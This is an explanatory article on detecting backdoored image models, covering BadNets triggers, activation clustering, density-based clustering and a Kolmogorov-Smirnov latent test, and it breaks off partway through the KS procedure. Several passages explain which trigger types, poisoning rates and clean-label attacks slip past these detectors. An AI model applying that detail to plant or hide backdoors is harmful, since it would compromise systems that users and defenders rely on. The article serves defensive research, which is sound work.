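# Detecting backdoored image models from their activations, latent distributions and outputs: activation clustering, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MNTD

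## Backdoors in image models and where a detector can look

A backdoor, or Trojan, in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs the network works as expected, so ordinary testing does not find the backdoor. The earliest demonstrations date from 2017, and most work since then has dealt with image classifiers.

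Several methods for finding a backdoored network do not require knowing the trigger. Activation clustering groups the network's activations and looks for a group that does not belong. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a general statistical test, compares the distribution of an encoder's output values on suspect images with the distribution on clean ones. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a separate classifier to judge whether a whole model is backdoored.

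### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign network on 8,612 American road images with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Their trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

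A buyer who tests this network on held-out photographs will accept it, because none of the photographs shows a sticker. Average accuracy masks some changes by class (accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and rose from 91.0% to 93.3% on warning signs), and the buyer has no clean version of the network for comparison.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images with a small perturbation that makes a network without a backdoor err. The attacker must compute that perturbation to suit the image or the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a convenient trigger, and the network then learns to respond to it.

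### How a backdoor arrives

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who can change some of the training images and their labels but cannot alter the training process or the finished model. The attacker could be a crowdsourcing worker or someone who broke into a careless data supplier's systems. Because the victim trains the network, the victim still has the training set and can search it for the poisoned images.

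A supplier can also deliver a model that is already backdoored. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this full control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, meaning that the attacker chooses the data, labels, loss function and training settings. Some attackers edit the weights of a finished model directly, which leaves no poisoned data. The customer gets a model file or a query interface, and may have a few clean images of their own.

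The last route is a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers for other components to use. Many developers download one and build on it. Gu and colleagues tested a similar case by taking their backdoored network for American traffic signs, keeping its convolutional layers (the part that extracts visual features) and retraining the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an equivalent network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The backdoor survived in weakened form, and the Swedish developer could not have found it by inspecting the training images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later attacks on encoders passed backdoors on to a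 broad range of downstream classifiers.

### Activations and latents

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function φ. Gu and colleagues write the resulting values, called activations, as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the image. Detectors mostly use the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network directly computes its class scores.

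An invented example network has only three units in that layer. Unit 1 responds to a red octagon, unit 2 to black digits on white, and unit 3 to a yellow square. The stop score equals unit 1's activation, the speed-limit score is the sum of the other two activations, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities.

| Image | Activations | Stop score | Speed-limit score | Probability of "speed limit" |
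|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | (2.1, 0.2, 0.0) | 2.1 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Clean speed-limit sign | (0.1, 2.0, 0.0) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 87% |
| Stop sign with sticker | (2.0, 0.2, 3.0) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 77% |

The last two images get the same label with similar confidence, but their activations lie about 4.0 apart. Another ordinary speed-limit sign at (0.2, 1.8, 0.0) would lie only 0.2 from the first. The stickered sign is therefore easy to spot from the activations and much harder to spot from the outputs. The assumption that triggered and clean inputs form distinguishable groups in this way is called latent separability, and much of the work on stealthy triggers is an attempt to break it.

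Gu and colleagues studied a version of the traffic-sign network that assigned triggered signs to random wrong classes. In its last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that fired if and only if the sticker was present.

An encoder turns an image into a latent, which is a vector or grid of numbers, and gives no class scores. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026), an attack paper that also tests detectors, works with the encoders of three open image generators, whose latents have 4 or 16 channels. A backdoor in such an encoder produces a wrong latent instead of a wrong label, so a defender cannot check the images class by class.

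### Triggers and goals

The yellow square is a patch trigger, which replaces a small region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. A blended trigger is overlaid faintly on the whole image. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, illustrates it with a Hello Kitty drawing spread across a photograph. A geometric warp bends the image slightly without adding a pattern; WaNet is the usual example. Image-dependent triggers come from a generator network that makes a different pattern for each image. Abbasi and colleagues point out that this defeats defences that assume one reusable trigger.

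Patches, blends and warps all still work on current benchmarks. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted, was 100% for the patch, 99.8% for the blended pattern and 98.5% for the warp. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 93.4% and 94.5%, against 94.7% for a clean model. The subtler triggers did clearly worse than the patch when much less of the training set was poisoned. With 0.3% poisoned on Imagenette, a set of larger images, the patch succeeded on 86.7% of triggered images, the blend on 73.5% and the warp on 61.0%. The warp also lowered clean accuracy from 87.7% to 79.1%, a loss that a careful buyer might notice.

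An attack can therefore be stealthy in several ways. Tajalli and colleagues separately measure how much a trigger changes the image, how far it separates the activations and how strongly its effect is concentrated in particular parts of the network. Attacks that score low on one measure often score high on another.

Attacks also differ in what the trigger does. In a single-target attack, the model assigns every triggered image to one class. In an all-to-all attack, it assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one, so a handwritten 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Some detectors search for a single class that images from every other class can be pushed into with unusually small changes, but an all-to-all backdoor creates no such class. Most poisoning attacks mislabel the triggered images, but a clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, so a person checking the data by eye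 sees nothing odd.

### Three questions a defender can ask

Xu and colleagues distinguish dataset-level, input-level and model-level detection. A company that suspects that the traffic-sign network has a backdoor could use dataset-level detection to find out whether the training set is poisoned and, if so, which images to delete. It could use input-level detection to check whether a new photograph from the camera carries a trigger, and model-level detection to check whether the network itself has a backdoor before putting it into a car.

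Xu and colleagues argue for testing the model itself. Tests of the data miss any attacker who edited the weights, and tests of inputs slow down every query, whereas a model needs to be examined only once. The argument is fair, though they were proposing a model-level detector themselves. If such a detector only labels a model "backdoored", the owner still doesn't know what the trigger is or which images were poisoned. If it wrongly labels a model "clean", no later check stops the trigger from reaching the network.

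Input-level tests can also work on a pre-trained encoder without labels. In *TrojanDec* (2025), the defender masks different parts of an image in turn and compares the resulting latents with the latent of the whole image. If the image contains a trigger, the latent changes sharply when a mask hides enough of it, so the similarities fall into two clusters, whereas those for a clean image form one.

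The table below lists what each of the three main methods requires. Shadow models are models the defender trains, some with backdoors and some without, as examples for MNTD's second classifier (the meta-classifier).

| Method | Question | Reference data | Suspect inputs | Shadow models | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Is this training set poisoned, and which images? | The full training set with its labels; no trusted clean set | None beyond the training set | None | Activations of the last hidden layer |
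| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on latents | Is this batch of inputs triggered? | Clean images (1,000 in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*) | A batch (1 to 100 images in the same test) | None | The encoder's latents |
| MNTD | Is this model backdoored? | A small clean set (2% of the benchmark's training images in most tests) | None | 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored in the main experiments | Outputs only |

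Activation clustering, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MNTD do not inspect a model's weights. Some other detectors do, and others try to reconstruct the trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) classes these two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion, as separate families.

Recent attack papers tend to group the three methods together. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* lists all of them as "latent-space defenses", and *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) uses nearly the same heading for activation clustering. The label obscures the methods' origins. Chen and colleagues developed activation clustering as a way to clean an untrusted training set. MNTD uses only the model's outputs on a small set of queries, not its internals, so the 2024 paper on weight classification places it under functional analysis,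 apart from activation analysis. The label makes more sense for encoders, since an encoder's output is its latent.

Detection methods are sometimes tested on a different task from the one they were designed for. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* applies activation clustering to an encoder to separate 500 clean images from their 500 triggered copies. This test has no suspect training set and no class labels. A failure on this test is evidence about encoders, but it does not show that the method fails at the task Chen and colleagues designed it for.

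### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Published results use several measures. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are labelled "speed limit", and 100 of those are really stop signs with stickers. The poisoning rate is 1% of the whole set and 10% of the class, so it helps to check which rate a paper reports. Guo and colleagues give the two rates separate symbols, α and β. They also leave images of the target class out of the attack success rate, because a network should classify a speed-limit sign as a speed limit even without the trigger.

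A detector now goes through the 1,000 images labelled "speed limit":

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the trigger | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Clean | 30 (false positives, FP) | 870 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

- Accuracy is the share of correct decisions: (90 + 870) / 1,000 = 96%.
- The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
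- The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake: 30 / 900 = 3.3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that do carry the trigger: 90 / 120 = 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 / 220, or about 82%.

Accuracy overstates a detector's performance when few images are poisoned. If 100 of 1,000 images are poisoned, a detector that passes all of them has 90% accuracy but a true positive rate and an F1 of zero. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Average accuracy was 58.6%, but average F1 was only 15.8%. For the digit 1, accuracy was 58.9% and F1 was 0.07%, so the method found almost none of the poisoned images.

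All these figures depend on the detector's threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not. It equals the probability that a random backdoored case scores higher than a random clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50% on average. Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single easily reached class, on digit classifiers and recorded an AUC of 92.4% for single-target patch backdoors and 51.5% for all-to-all ones.

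A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors if the defender chooses a bad threshold. Results from different papers also can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues' F1 is calculated over images and Xu and colleagues' AUC over models, so the two measure different things even when both are close to 100%.

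## Activation clustering

Activation clustering searches an untrusted training set for poisoned images, which an attacker has marked with a trigger and relabelled. Chen and colleagues published the method in 2018 and released an implementation in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images with the same label produce distinguishable activations. For example, a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit should produce different activations from clean speed-limit signs, because the network still detects the features of a stop sign in it. The source class is the true class of the poisoned images (here, stop), and the target class is the class the attacker assigns them (speed limit).

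### The algorithm

The defender proceeds in six steps.

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training image through the trained network and store the activations of the last hidden layer as one vector.
3. Sort the vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA).
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
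6. Test whether either cluster consists of poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues settled most of these choices by trial. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, detection improved when they used only the last hidden layer. They suggest that earlier layers respond to low-level features, which carry little information about poison and add noise. Some dimensionality reduction is necessary because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the distances between points become so similar that near and far neighbours are hard to tell apart. ICA, which looks for combinations of activations that vary independently, worked better than principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Using 6, 10 or 14 components gave roughly equal results.

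The paper's text describes step 3 as sorting images by their training label, but its pseudocode sorts them by the class the network predicts. The difference rarely matters, because a trained network predicts the training label for nearly all of its training images. It would matter for a poisoned image that the network had failed to learn, which the pseudocode would leave in its source class.

### Why every class splits in two

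For each class, k-means looks for the two clusters that minimise the total squared distance between the activation vectors and the mean of their own cluster:

Σ ‖a − μ₁‖² (over all a in cluster 1) + Σ ‖a − μ₂‖² (over all a in cluster 2)

Suppose a clean class has ten images whose activations are the numbers 1 through 10. The squared distances from their mean add up to 82.5. Using k-means with two clusters separates 1–5 from 6–10 and reduces the total to 20, the lowest for any two-way split. The algorithm therefore splits an ordinary class in half. It also splits any other class whose images are not all identical, because a second mean always brings some points closer to a mean.

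If three poisoned images are added at 16, the division with the lowest total, 82.5, puts them in one cluster and the clean images in the other. The next best division has a total of 87. The clean class and the poisoned class are therefore both split into two clusters, and the defender has to work out which split indicates poisoning.

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Exclusionary reclassification tests a cluster by leaving it out. The defender trains a new network without the cluster's images and then runs those images through it. Let l be the number of images that the new network assigns to their training label, and p the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

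ExRe = l / p

and the defender treats the cluster as poisoned if the score falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 1 by default. The new network has not learned to associate the sticker with speed limits, so it classifies a stickered stop sign as a stop sign. The most common other class also tells the defender what the source class was.

Relative size is cheaper, since it requires no retraining. With n₁ and n₂ images in the two clusters, the defender calculates

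smaller share = min(n₁, n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

and flags the smaller cluster if this share is below the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, k-means separated poisoned from clean images more than 99% of the time, so a class with 15% poison split about 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is

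s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the class gets the average over all its images. In the invented traffic-sign network of the previous section, two clean speed-limit signs lay 0.2 apart and a stickered stop sign lay 4.0 away from one of them. That sign would score (4.0 − 0.2) / 4.0 = 0.95. Real activations are far less tidy, and the highest value that Chen and colleagues report for any class is 0.33. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender who has no clean data to calibrate on.

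The results for the digit 0 show all three tests working. The attacker had added a small pattern to the corner of some nines and labelled them as zeros. These altered nines made up 15% of the images labelled as zeros.

| Digit 0 | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster sizes | 85% and 15% | 47% and 53% |
| Silhouette score | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Left-out images that the new network assigns to their training label | 1% | 96% |
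| Left-out images that it assigns to the source class | 90% | – |
| ExRe score | 0.01 | 15.18 |

In a class of 1,000 images, k-means would form one cluster of 850 and another of 150. After retraining without the 150, the new network would classify one or two of them as zeros and about 135 as nines, a ratio of about 0.01. A defender who assumed that no attacker could poison more than 20% of a class would also flag the cluster by its size. The silhouette score of 0.21 is above the suggested thresholds too, while the clean class passes every test.

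The percentages and ratios in the published results are not always consistent. If 96% of the left-out clean images keep their label, at most 4% can go to any other class, so the ratio should be at least 24, but the published figure is 15.18. Chen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It doesn't affect the verdict, since both ratios are far above 1.

### Weak cases in the original results

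Chen and colleagues applied the three tests to clean and poisoned versions of ten classes from MNIST, LISA (a set of American road signs) and a set of film reviews. The table shows four of the harder classes.

| Class | Poisoned share of the class | Clusters when poisoned | Clusters when clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | ExRe, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% | 85% and 15% | 57% and 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
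| Digit 4 | 15% | 85% and 15% | 70% and 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 85% and 15% | 63% and 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 71% and 29% | 55% and 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |

The silhouette score fails most clearly on the warning signs, where it is 0.09 both with 30% poison and with none, although Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes scored "consistently higher" than the same classes when clean. No threshold works for all ten classes. At 0.15, the defender misses the warning signs, the speed-limit signs and the digit 2. At 0.10, three clean classes with a score of 0.11 cause false alarms, and the defender still misses the warning signs. A threshold of 0.12 would have been best, with no false alarms and two misses out of ten, but a defender could not have known that in advance.

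Relative cluster size barely distinguishes the poisoned warning signs, which split 71 to 29, from the clean digit 4, which split 70 to 30. The size test works well only when the poisoned share is clearly smaller than the smaller cluster of a clean class.

Exclusionary reclassification gave the right result for all ten classes. The highest ratio for a poisoned class was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one was 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 separates them. For the warning signs, k-means had found the poisoned images, but the silhouette score did not flag them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend exclusionary reclassification, although it requires training at least one more network. They also tried the gap statistic, which compares how well one and two clusters fit the data, but it was largely unsuccessful.

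A person can also check the result by looking at the images. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in each cluster and also arranged them as a mosaic of thumbnails. In the suspicious cluster of the speed-limit class, the mosaic plainly consists of stop signs with a yellow note on them. This check is quick and convincing when the trigger is visible and the images are mislabelled, but much less useful when the trigger is faint and the labels are correct.

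### The original experiments and the repair step

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on MNIST with an all-to-all attack. With 10% of the data poisoned, it separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 of 99.96%, compared with 58.6% accuracy for the raw-pixel baseline. Its results were nearly identical at 15% and 33% poison, but its advantage was smaller at 33% than at the lower rates because the baseline improved to 90.8% accuracy and an F1 of 86.4% when a third of each class was poisoned.

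On LISA, they combined the signs into five classes, added a yellow note to images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. Detection was perfect at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. They did not test lower rates because they could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. Other attackers have planted working backdoors with much less, so that limit is specific to this set-up.

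They then tested classes that contain several kinds of image, because k-means might separate those kinds and leave the poison spread across both clusters. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with triggered sixes, or with triggered fours, fives and sixes together. They also poisoned the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed-limit signs. Accuracy was at least 99.9% and F1 at least 99.68% in every case.

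Their explanation is that the network must learn to tell the source and target classes apart, but training doesn't require it to tell a 7 from an 8 once they share a label. A plot of the activations supports this. The poisoned images lie close to the clean fours, fives and sixes, and the three digits in the merged class overlap. This explanation depends on a poisoned image keeping the activations of its source class, and attacks aimed at separability try to prevent that.

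After detection, the defender can delete the poisoned images and train from scratch, or relabel them with their source class and continue training. Chen and colleagues tried relabelling on an MNIST network trained on data that was 33% poisoned. For each digit, the network's error on a mix of clean and triggered test images fell from between 31% and 35% to between 0% and 1.6%. The repair took 14 epochs (passes through the data) on the relabelled images alone, compared with 80 epochs on the full set to train a new network. Relabelling requires knowing the source class, which exclusionary reclassification identifies.

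In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images belong to the target class, so a network trained without them should still give them their training label. The ratio l/p would be high and the cluster would pass as clean. There would also be no wrong labels to correct. Chen and colleagues considered only attackers who mislabel images, so clean-label attacks are outside their scope, but their best test can't be used to detect them.

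### Re-tests with ordinary triggers

Later researchers got much weaker results with activation clustering, even when nobody tried to hide the trigger from the detector. Xu and colleagues re-implemented it as one of their baselines when they introduced MNTD. For each task, they measured how well the ExRe score separated 256 backdoored networks from 256 clean ones.

| Data set | Patch trigger (AUC) | Blended trigger (AUC) |
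|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 74.6% |

These scores are well above chance but far below the near-perfect figures of 2018, partly because the task is different. Chen and colleagues designed the ratio to judge a cluster of images, whereas Xu and colleagues used it to score a whole network. Xu and colleagues warn that their comparison is unfair to two of the other baselines, which they adapted in a similar way, but they do not say the same of activation clustering.

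Xu and colleagues also used different poisoned data. They took random images from the whole training set, applied the trigger, and added between 5% and 50% of the set's original size. The poisoned share of the target class is r / (q + r), where r is this rate and q is the target class's original share of the data. With ten equal classes, this ranges from 33% to 83%, and poisoned images would have made up most of the target class in roughly nine out of ten backdoored networks. The triggered images also came from all ten classes, so no single source class could dominate p, and about a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class, which raises l. On this arithmetic, a poisoned cluster would have a ratio near 1 instead of near 0. The re-test is good evidence that the score depends on the kind of attack, but weaker evidence about how well k-means separates the images.

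Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tested the clustering more directly. They varied the poisoned share of the target class from a few percent to 55% and repeated each attack on MNIST with each of the ten digits as the target. For activation clustering, they used relative size as the score and set the threshold to bring the false positive rate on clean validation images as close as possible to 5%. The table shows the results for a 3-by-3-pixel trigger with mislabelled images, from the paper's 2023 preprint.

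| Poisoned share of the target class | AUC | True positive rate at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56.3% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 62.8% | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 75.7% | 39.5% |
| 18.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The method works almost perfectly at around 20% to 25% poison and fails on both sides of that range, for different reasons. At 55%, the poisoned images form the larger cluster, so the size test flags the clean images and the AUC falls to nearly zero. At 35.9%, the ranking is excellent, but the smaller cluster exceeds the size threshold, so the detector flags neither cluster. Both failures come from the size test. Exclusionary reclassification, which Guo and colleagues did not use, does not depend on which cluster is smaller.

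The failure at low poisoning rates is more serious because k-means itself produces the wrong clusters. In the example with ten clean images at 1 to 10, three poisoned images at 16 got their own cluster. With only one poisoned image at 16, isolating it still gives a within-cluster sum of squares of 82.5, but separating 1–7 from 8, 9, 10 and 16 gives 66.75, so k-means groups it with three clean images. The trigger has exactly the same effect on the activations as before, but there are too few poisoned images to outweigh the spread of the clean class. None of the three tests can correct for this, since no cluster consists mainly of poisoned images.

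Low poisoning rates are also the realistic case, since an attacker has good reason to poison as few images as possible. Guo and colleagues saw the same decline on other data. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the AUC of activation clustering fell to 77% as the poisoning rate decreased. With a warp trigger, the method did well at high rates and poorly at very low ones. On MNIST with correctly labelled poison, its AUC was close to chance at poisoning rates of 6.9% and 9.6%, and reached only 75% at a rate of 18.6%.

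Another reason for doubt, which Guo and colleagues point out, is that a clean class with a lot of internal variety forms several clusters of its own. This violates the method's assumption that there is one clean group and one poisoned group. The merged-digit results of Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they come from MNIST, a very simple data set. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, provide evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They downloaded 20 ordinary ImageNet networks and calculated silhouette scores for sets of validation images, with and without triggered images mixed in. The two groups of scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images.

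Tao and colleagues studied natural backdoors, which are fixed patterns that nobody planted but that push most images into one class because of features the network learned from clean data. In one network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image moved 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. Because the network learned these features from ordinary images, the triggered images are unlikely to form a separate cluster, and failing to detect them is little evidence about how well the method detects planted backdoors. The high silhouette scores of the clean sets matter more, because they mean that a fixed threshold can raise false alarms on large, varied data whatever the attacker does. The validation set has only about 50 images per class, so some of the scatter may be noise.

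### Density-based clustering with centroid analysis

Guo and colleagues proposed repairing the method by replacing k-means with an algorithm that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, and replacing the tests of cluster size and shape with a direct check of whether a cluster's activations can make the network misclassify. Unlike activation clustering, their version requires a small set of clean images from every class.

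For each class, the defender first reduces the activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then clusters them with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a set distance of it (0.8 in these experiments). Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with the points around them. A small, dense group of poisoned images can therefore form its own cluster next to a much larger clean one, and a varied clean class can form any number of clusters. The defender immediately treats points outside every cluster as poisoned, but there are usually very few of them.

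The second half returns to the full activation vectors. For each cluster, the defender calculates its centroid, which is the average activation vector, and subtracts the average for the clean reference images of the same class:

β = mean(cluster) − mean(clean reference images of the class)

If the cluster is clean, β is small and reflects ordinary variation. If it is poisoned, β contains the network's response to the trigger. The defender then adds β to the activations of clean images from all other classes, sets any negative values to zero and lets the rest of the network classify the result. The misclassification ratio MR is the share of these images that now land in the class under test, and the cluster counts as poisoned if

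MR ≥ 1 − θ

where θ is a threshold that the defender chooses on clean data.

Suppose the poison in the three-unit traffic-sign network is correctly labelled, and a cluster of speed-limit signs with stickers has average activations of (0.1, 2.0, 3.0), while clean speed-limit signs average (0.1, 2.0, 0.0). Then β is (0, 0, 3.0), which is the response to the sticker alone. Adding β to a clean stop sign's activations of (2.1, 0.2, 0.0) gives (2.1, 0.2, 3.0). The stop score is 2.1 and the speed-limit score is 3.2, so the network classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. If the poison is mislabelled, β also contains traces of the source classes, but the trigger's contribution remains.

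The check tests for the effect of a backdoor, so it works regardless of the cluster's size or whether its labels are right. On CIFAR-10, the threshold θ was 0.98, so a cluster counted as poisoned if β moved as few as 2% of the clean images. A threshold this sensitive only works because clean clusters move almost no images.

The improvement was large. On MNIST with the 3 by 3 trigger, the AUC was 94.9% at a 2.5% poisoning rate and at least 99.4% at every higher rate, including 55%. The averages over all poisoning rates were as follows.

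| Data and attack | Activation clustering (AUC) | Density-based method (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 by 3 patch, mislabelled | 72.8% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, brightness ramp, mislabelled | 73.3% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, 3 by 3 patch, correct labels | 78.5% | 98.1% |
| Traffic signs, wave pattern, mislabelled | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Fashion items, brightness ramp, correct labels | 90.0% | 99.7% |

A single way of setting the threshold also worked across tasks. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 99.6% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones, averaged over a patch trigger, a patch trigger that worked on only one source class, and a warping trigger. On a face-recognition task, where images of the same person vary a lot, the figures were 98.8% and 0.0%. When one network had three triggers, each for a different person, they were 99.7% and 0.6%.

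On MNIST with correctly labelled poison, two other detectors that use a small clean set, SCAn and Beatrix, had average AUCs of 98.4% and 99.0%, compared with 98.1% for the density-based method, so Guo and colleagues' claim that their method always outperforms earlier ones is slightly too strong. It clearly outperformed activation clustering in every test, but unlike activation clustering, it uses trusted data. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from DBSCAN. Chen and colleagues tried DBSCAN in 2018 and found k-means faster and more accurate, but they reduced the data with ICA. Guo and colleagues used UMAP, and report that poisoned and clean images then separate well in every layer of the network.

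### Results since 2025

All the results above date from 2018 to 2024, and most come from small convolutional networks on small images. They show how activation clustering behaves and why, but they are too old to measure how it performs on current models. Guo and colleagues named vision transformers and generative models as cases that still needed testing.

Recent work tends to use activation clustering alongside other methods. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) combines it with spectral signatures to defend federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own data. Spectral signatures score each image by how far its activations extend along the direction in which its class's activations vary most. SCRUB-FL treats an image as suspicious if either method flags it. This catches more poisoned images than either method alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

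*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested the same two methods on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of small chest X-rays. With 1% of the whole set poisoned, activation clustering caught an average of 99.6% of the poisoned images over five runs (standard deviation 1.0 percentage points). On the unpoisoned set, it flagged none of the 4,708 images in any run. At 1% poisoning, every image that both methods flagged was poisoned.

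These figures are surprisingly good for such a low rate. If the target class held a quarter of the images, poisoned images equal to 1% of the whole set would make up 0.01 / (0.25 + 0.01), or just under 4%, of the class. Guo and colleagues found activation clustering close to useless on MNIST at that level. The distance between the groups may explain the difference, since a trigger that moves the activations far enough can be easy to find even when it is rare. In the ten-image example, k-means puts a single poisoned image at 16 in a cluster with clean images, but puts one at 20 in a separate cluster. This explanation is a guess, because *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* confirmed how many images were flagged and how many were poisoned, but not how k-means had assigned them to clusters.

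## Comparing latent distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a general statistical test from the 1930s. Papers that list it among backdoor defences apply it to the latents of an encoder, but there appears to be no standard backdoor detector by that name. Unlike activation clustering, the test requires trusted clean images, but it needs no labels or training, so it can be applied to encoders as easily as to classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues describe a broader family of defences, feature-space auditing, which looks for anomalies in the distribution of an encoder's outputs.

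The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is easy to compute but hard to turn into a reliable detector, mainly because the latent distributions of two sets of clean images also differ.

### The statistic

The empirical distribution function of a sample, F(x), is the share of its values that are no larger than x. It rises from 0 to 1 in steps, one at each value. If F and G are the functions of two samples, the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

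D = sup |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

D is 0 if the two functions are identical and 1 if every value in one sample lies below every value in the other. For the samples {0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9} and {0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2}, the gap between the functions can only change at these eight values, so it is enough to check those.

| x | F(x), first sample | G(x), second sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
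| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D is 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large when both samples come from the same distribution. Eight different values can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, all equally likely under that assumption. D is 0.25, the smallest possible value, in 16 of them and at least 0.5 in the other 54. The p-value is therefore 54/70, or about 0.77, so the samples provide no evidence of a difference.

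For large samples of n and m values there is a simple approximation. At the 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis of a common distribution if

D > 1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The constant c is the solution of 2·exp(−2c²) = 0.05. At the 1% level it is 1.628. With 1,000 values in each sample, the 5% threshold is 0.061. With four in each, the formula gives 0.96, so the difference would be significant only if the two samples did not overlap at all.

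### The procedure as a detector

A defender who wants to check a batch of images for triggers proceeds as follows.

1. Encode a reference batch of clean images.
2. Encode the suspect batch with the same encoder.
3. Choose which numbers from the latents to compare.
4. Compute D and treat the suspect batch as triggered if D exceeds the threshold.

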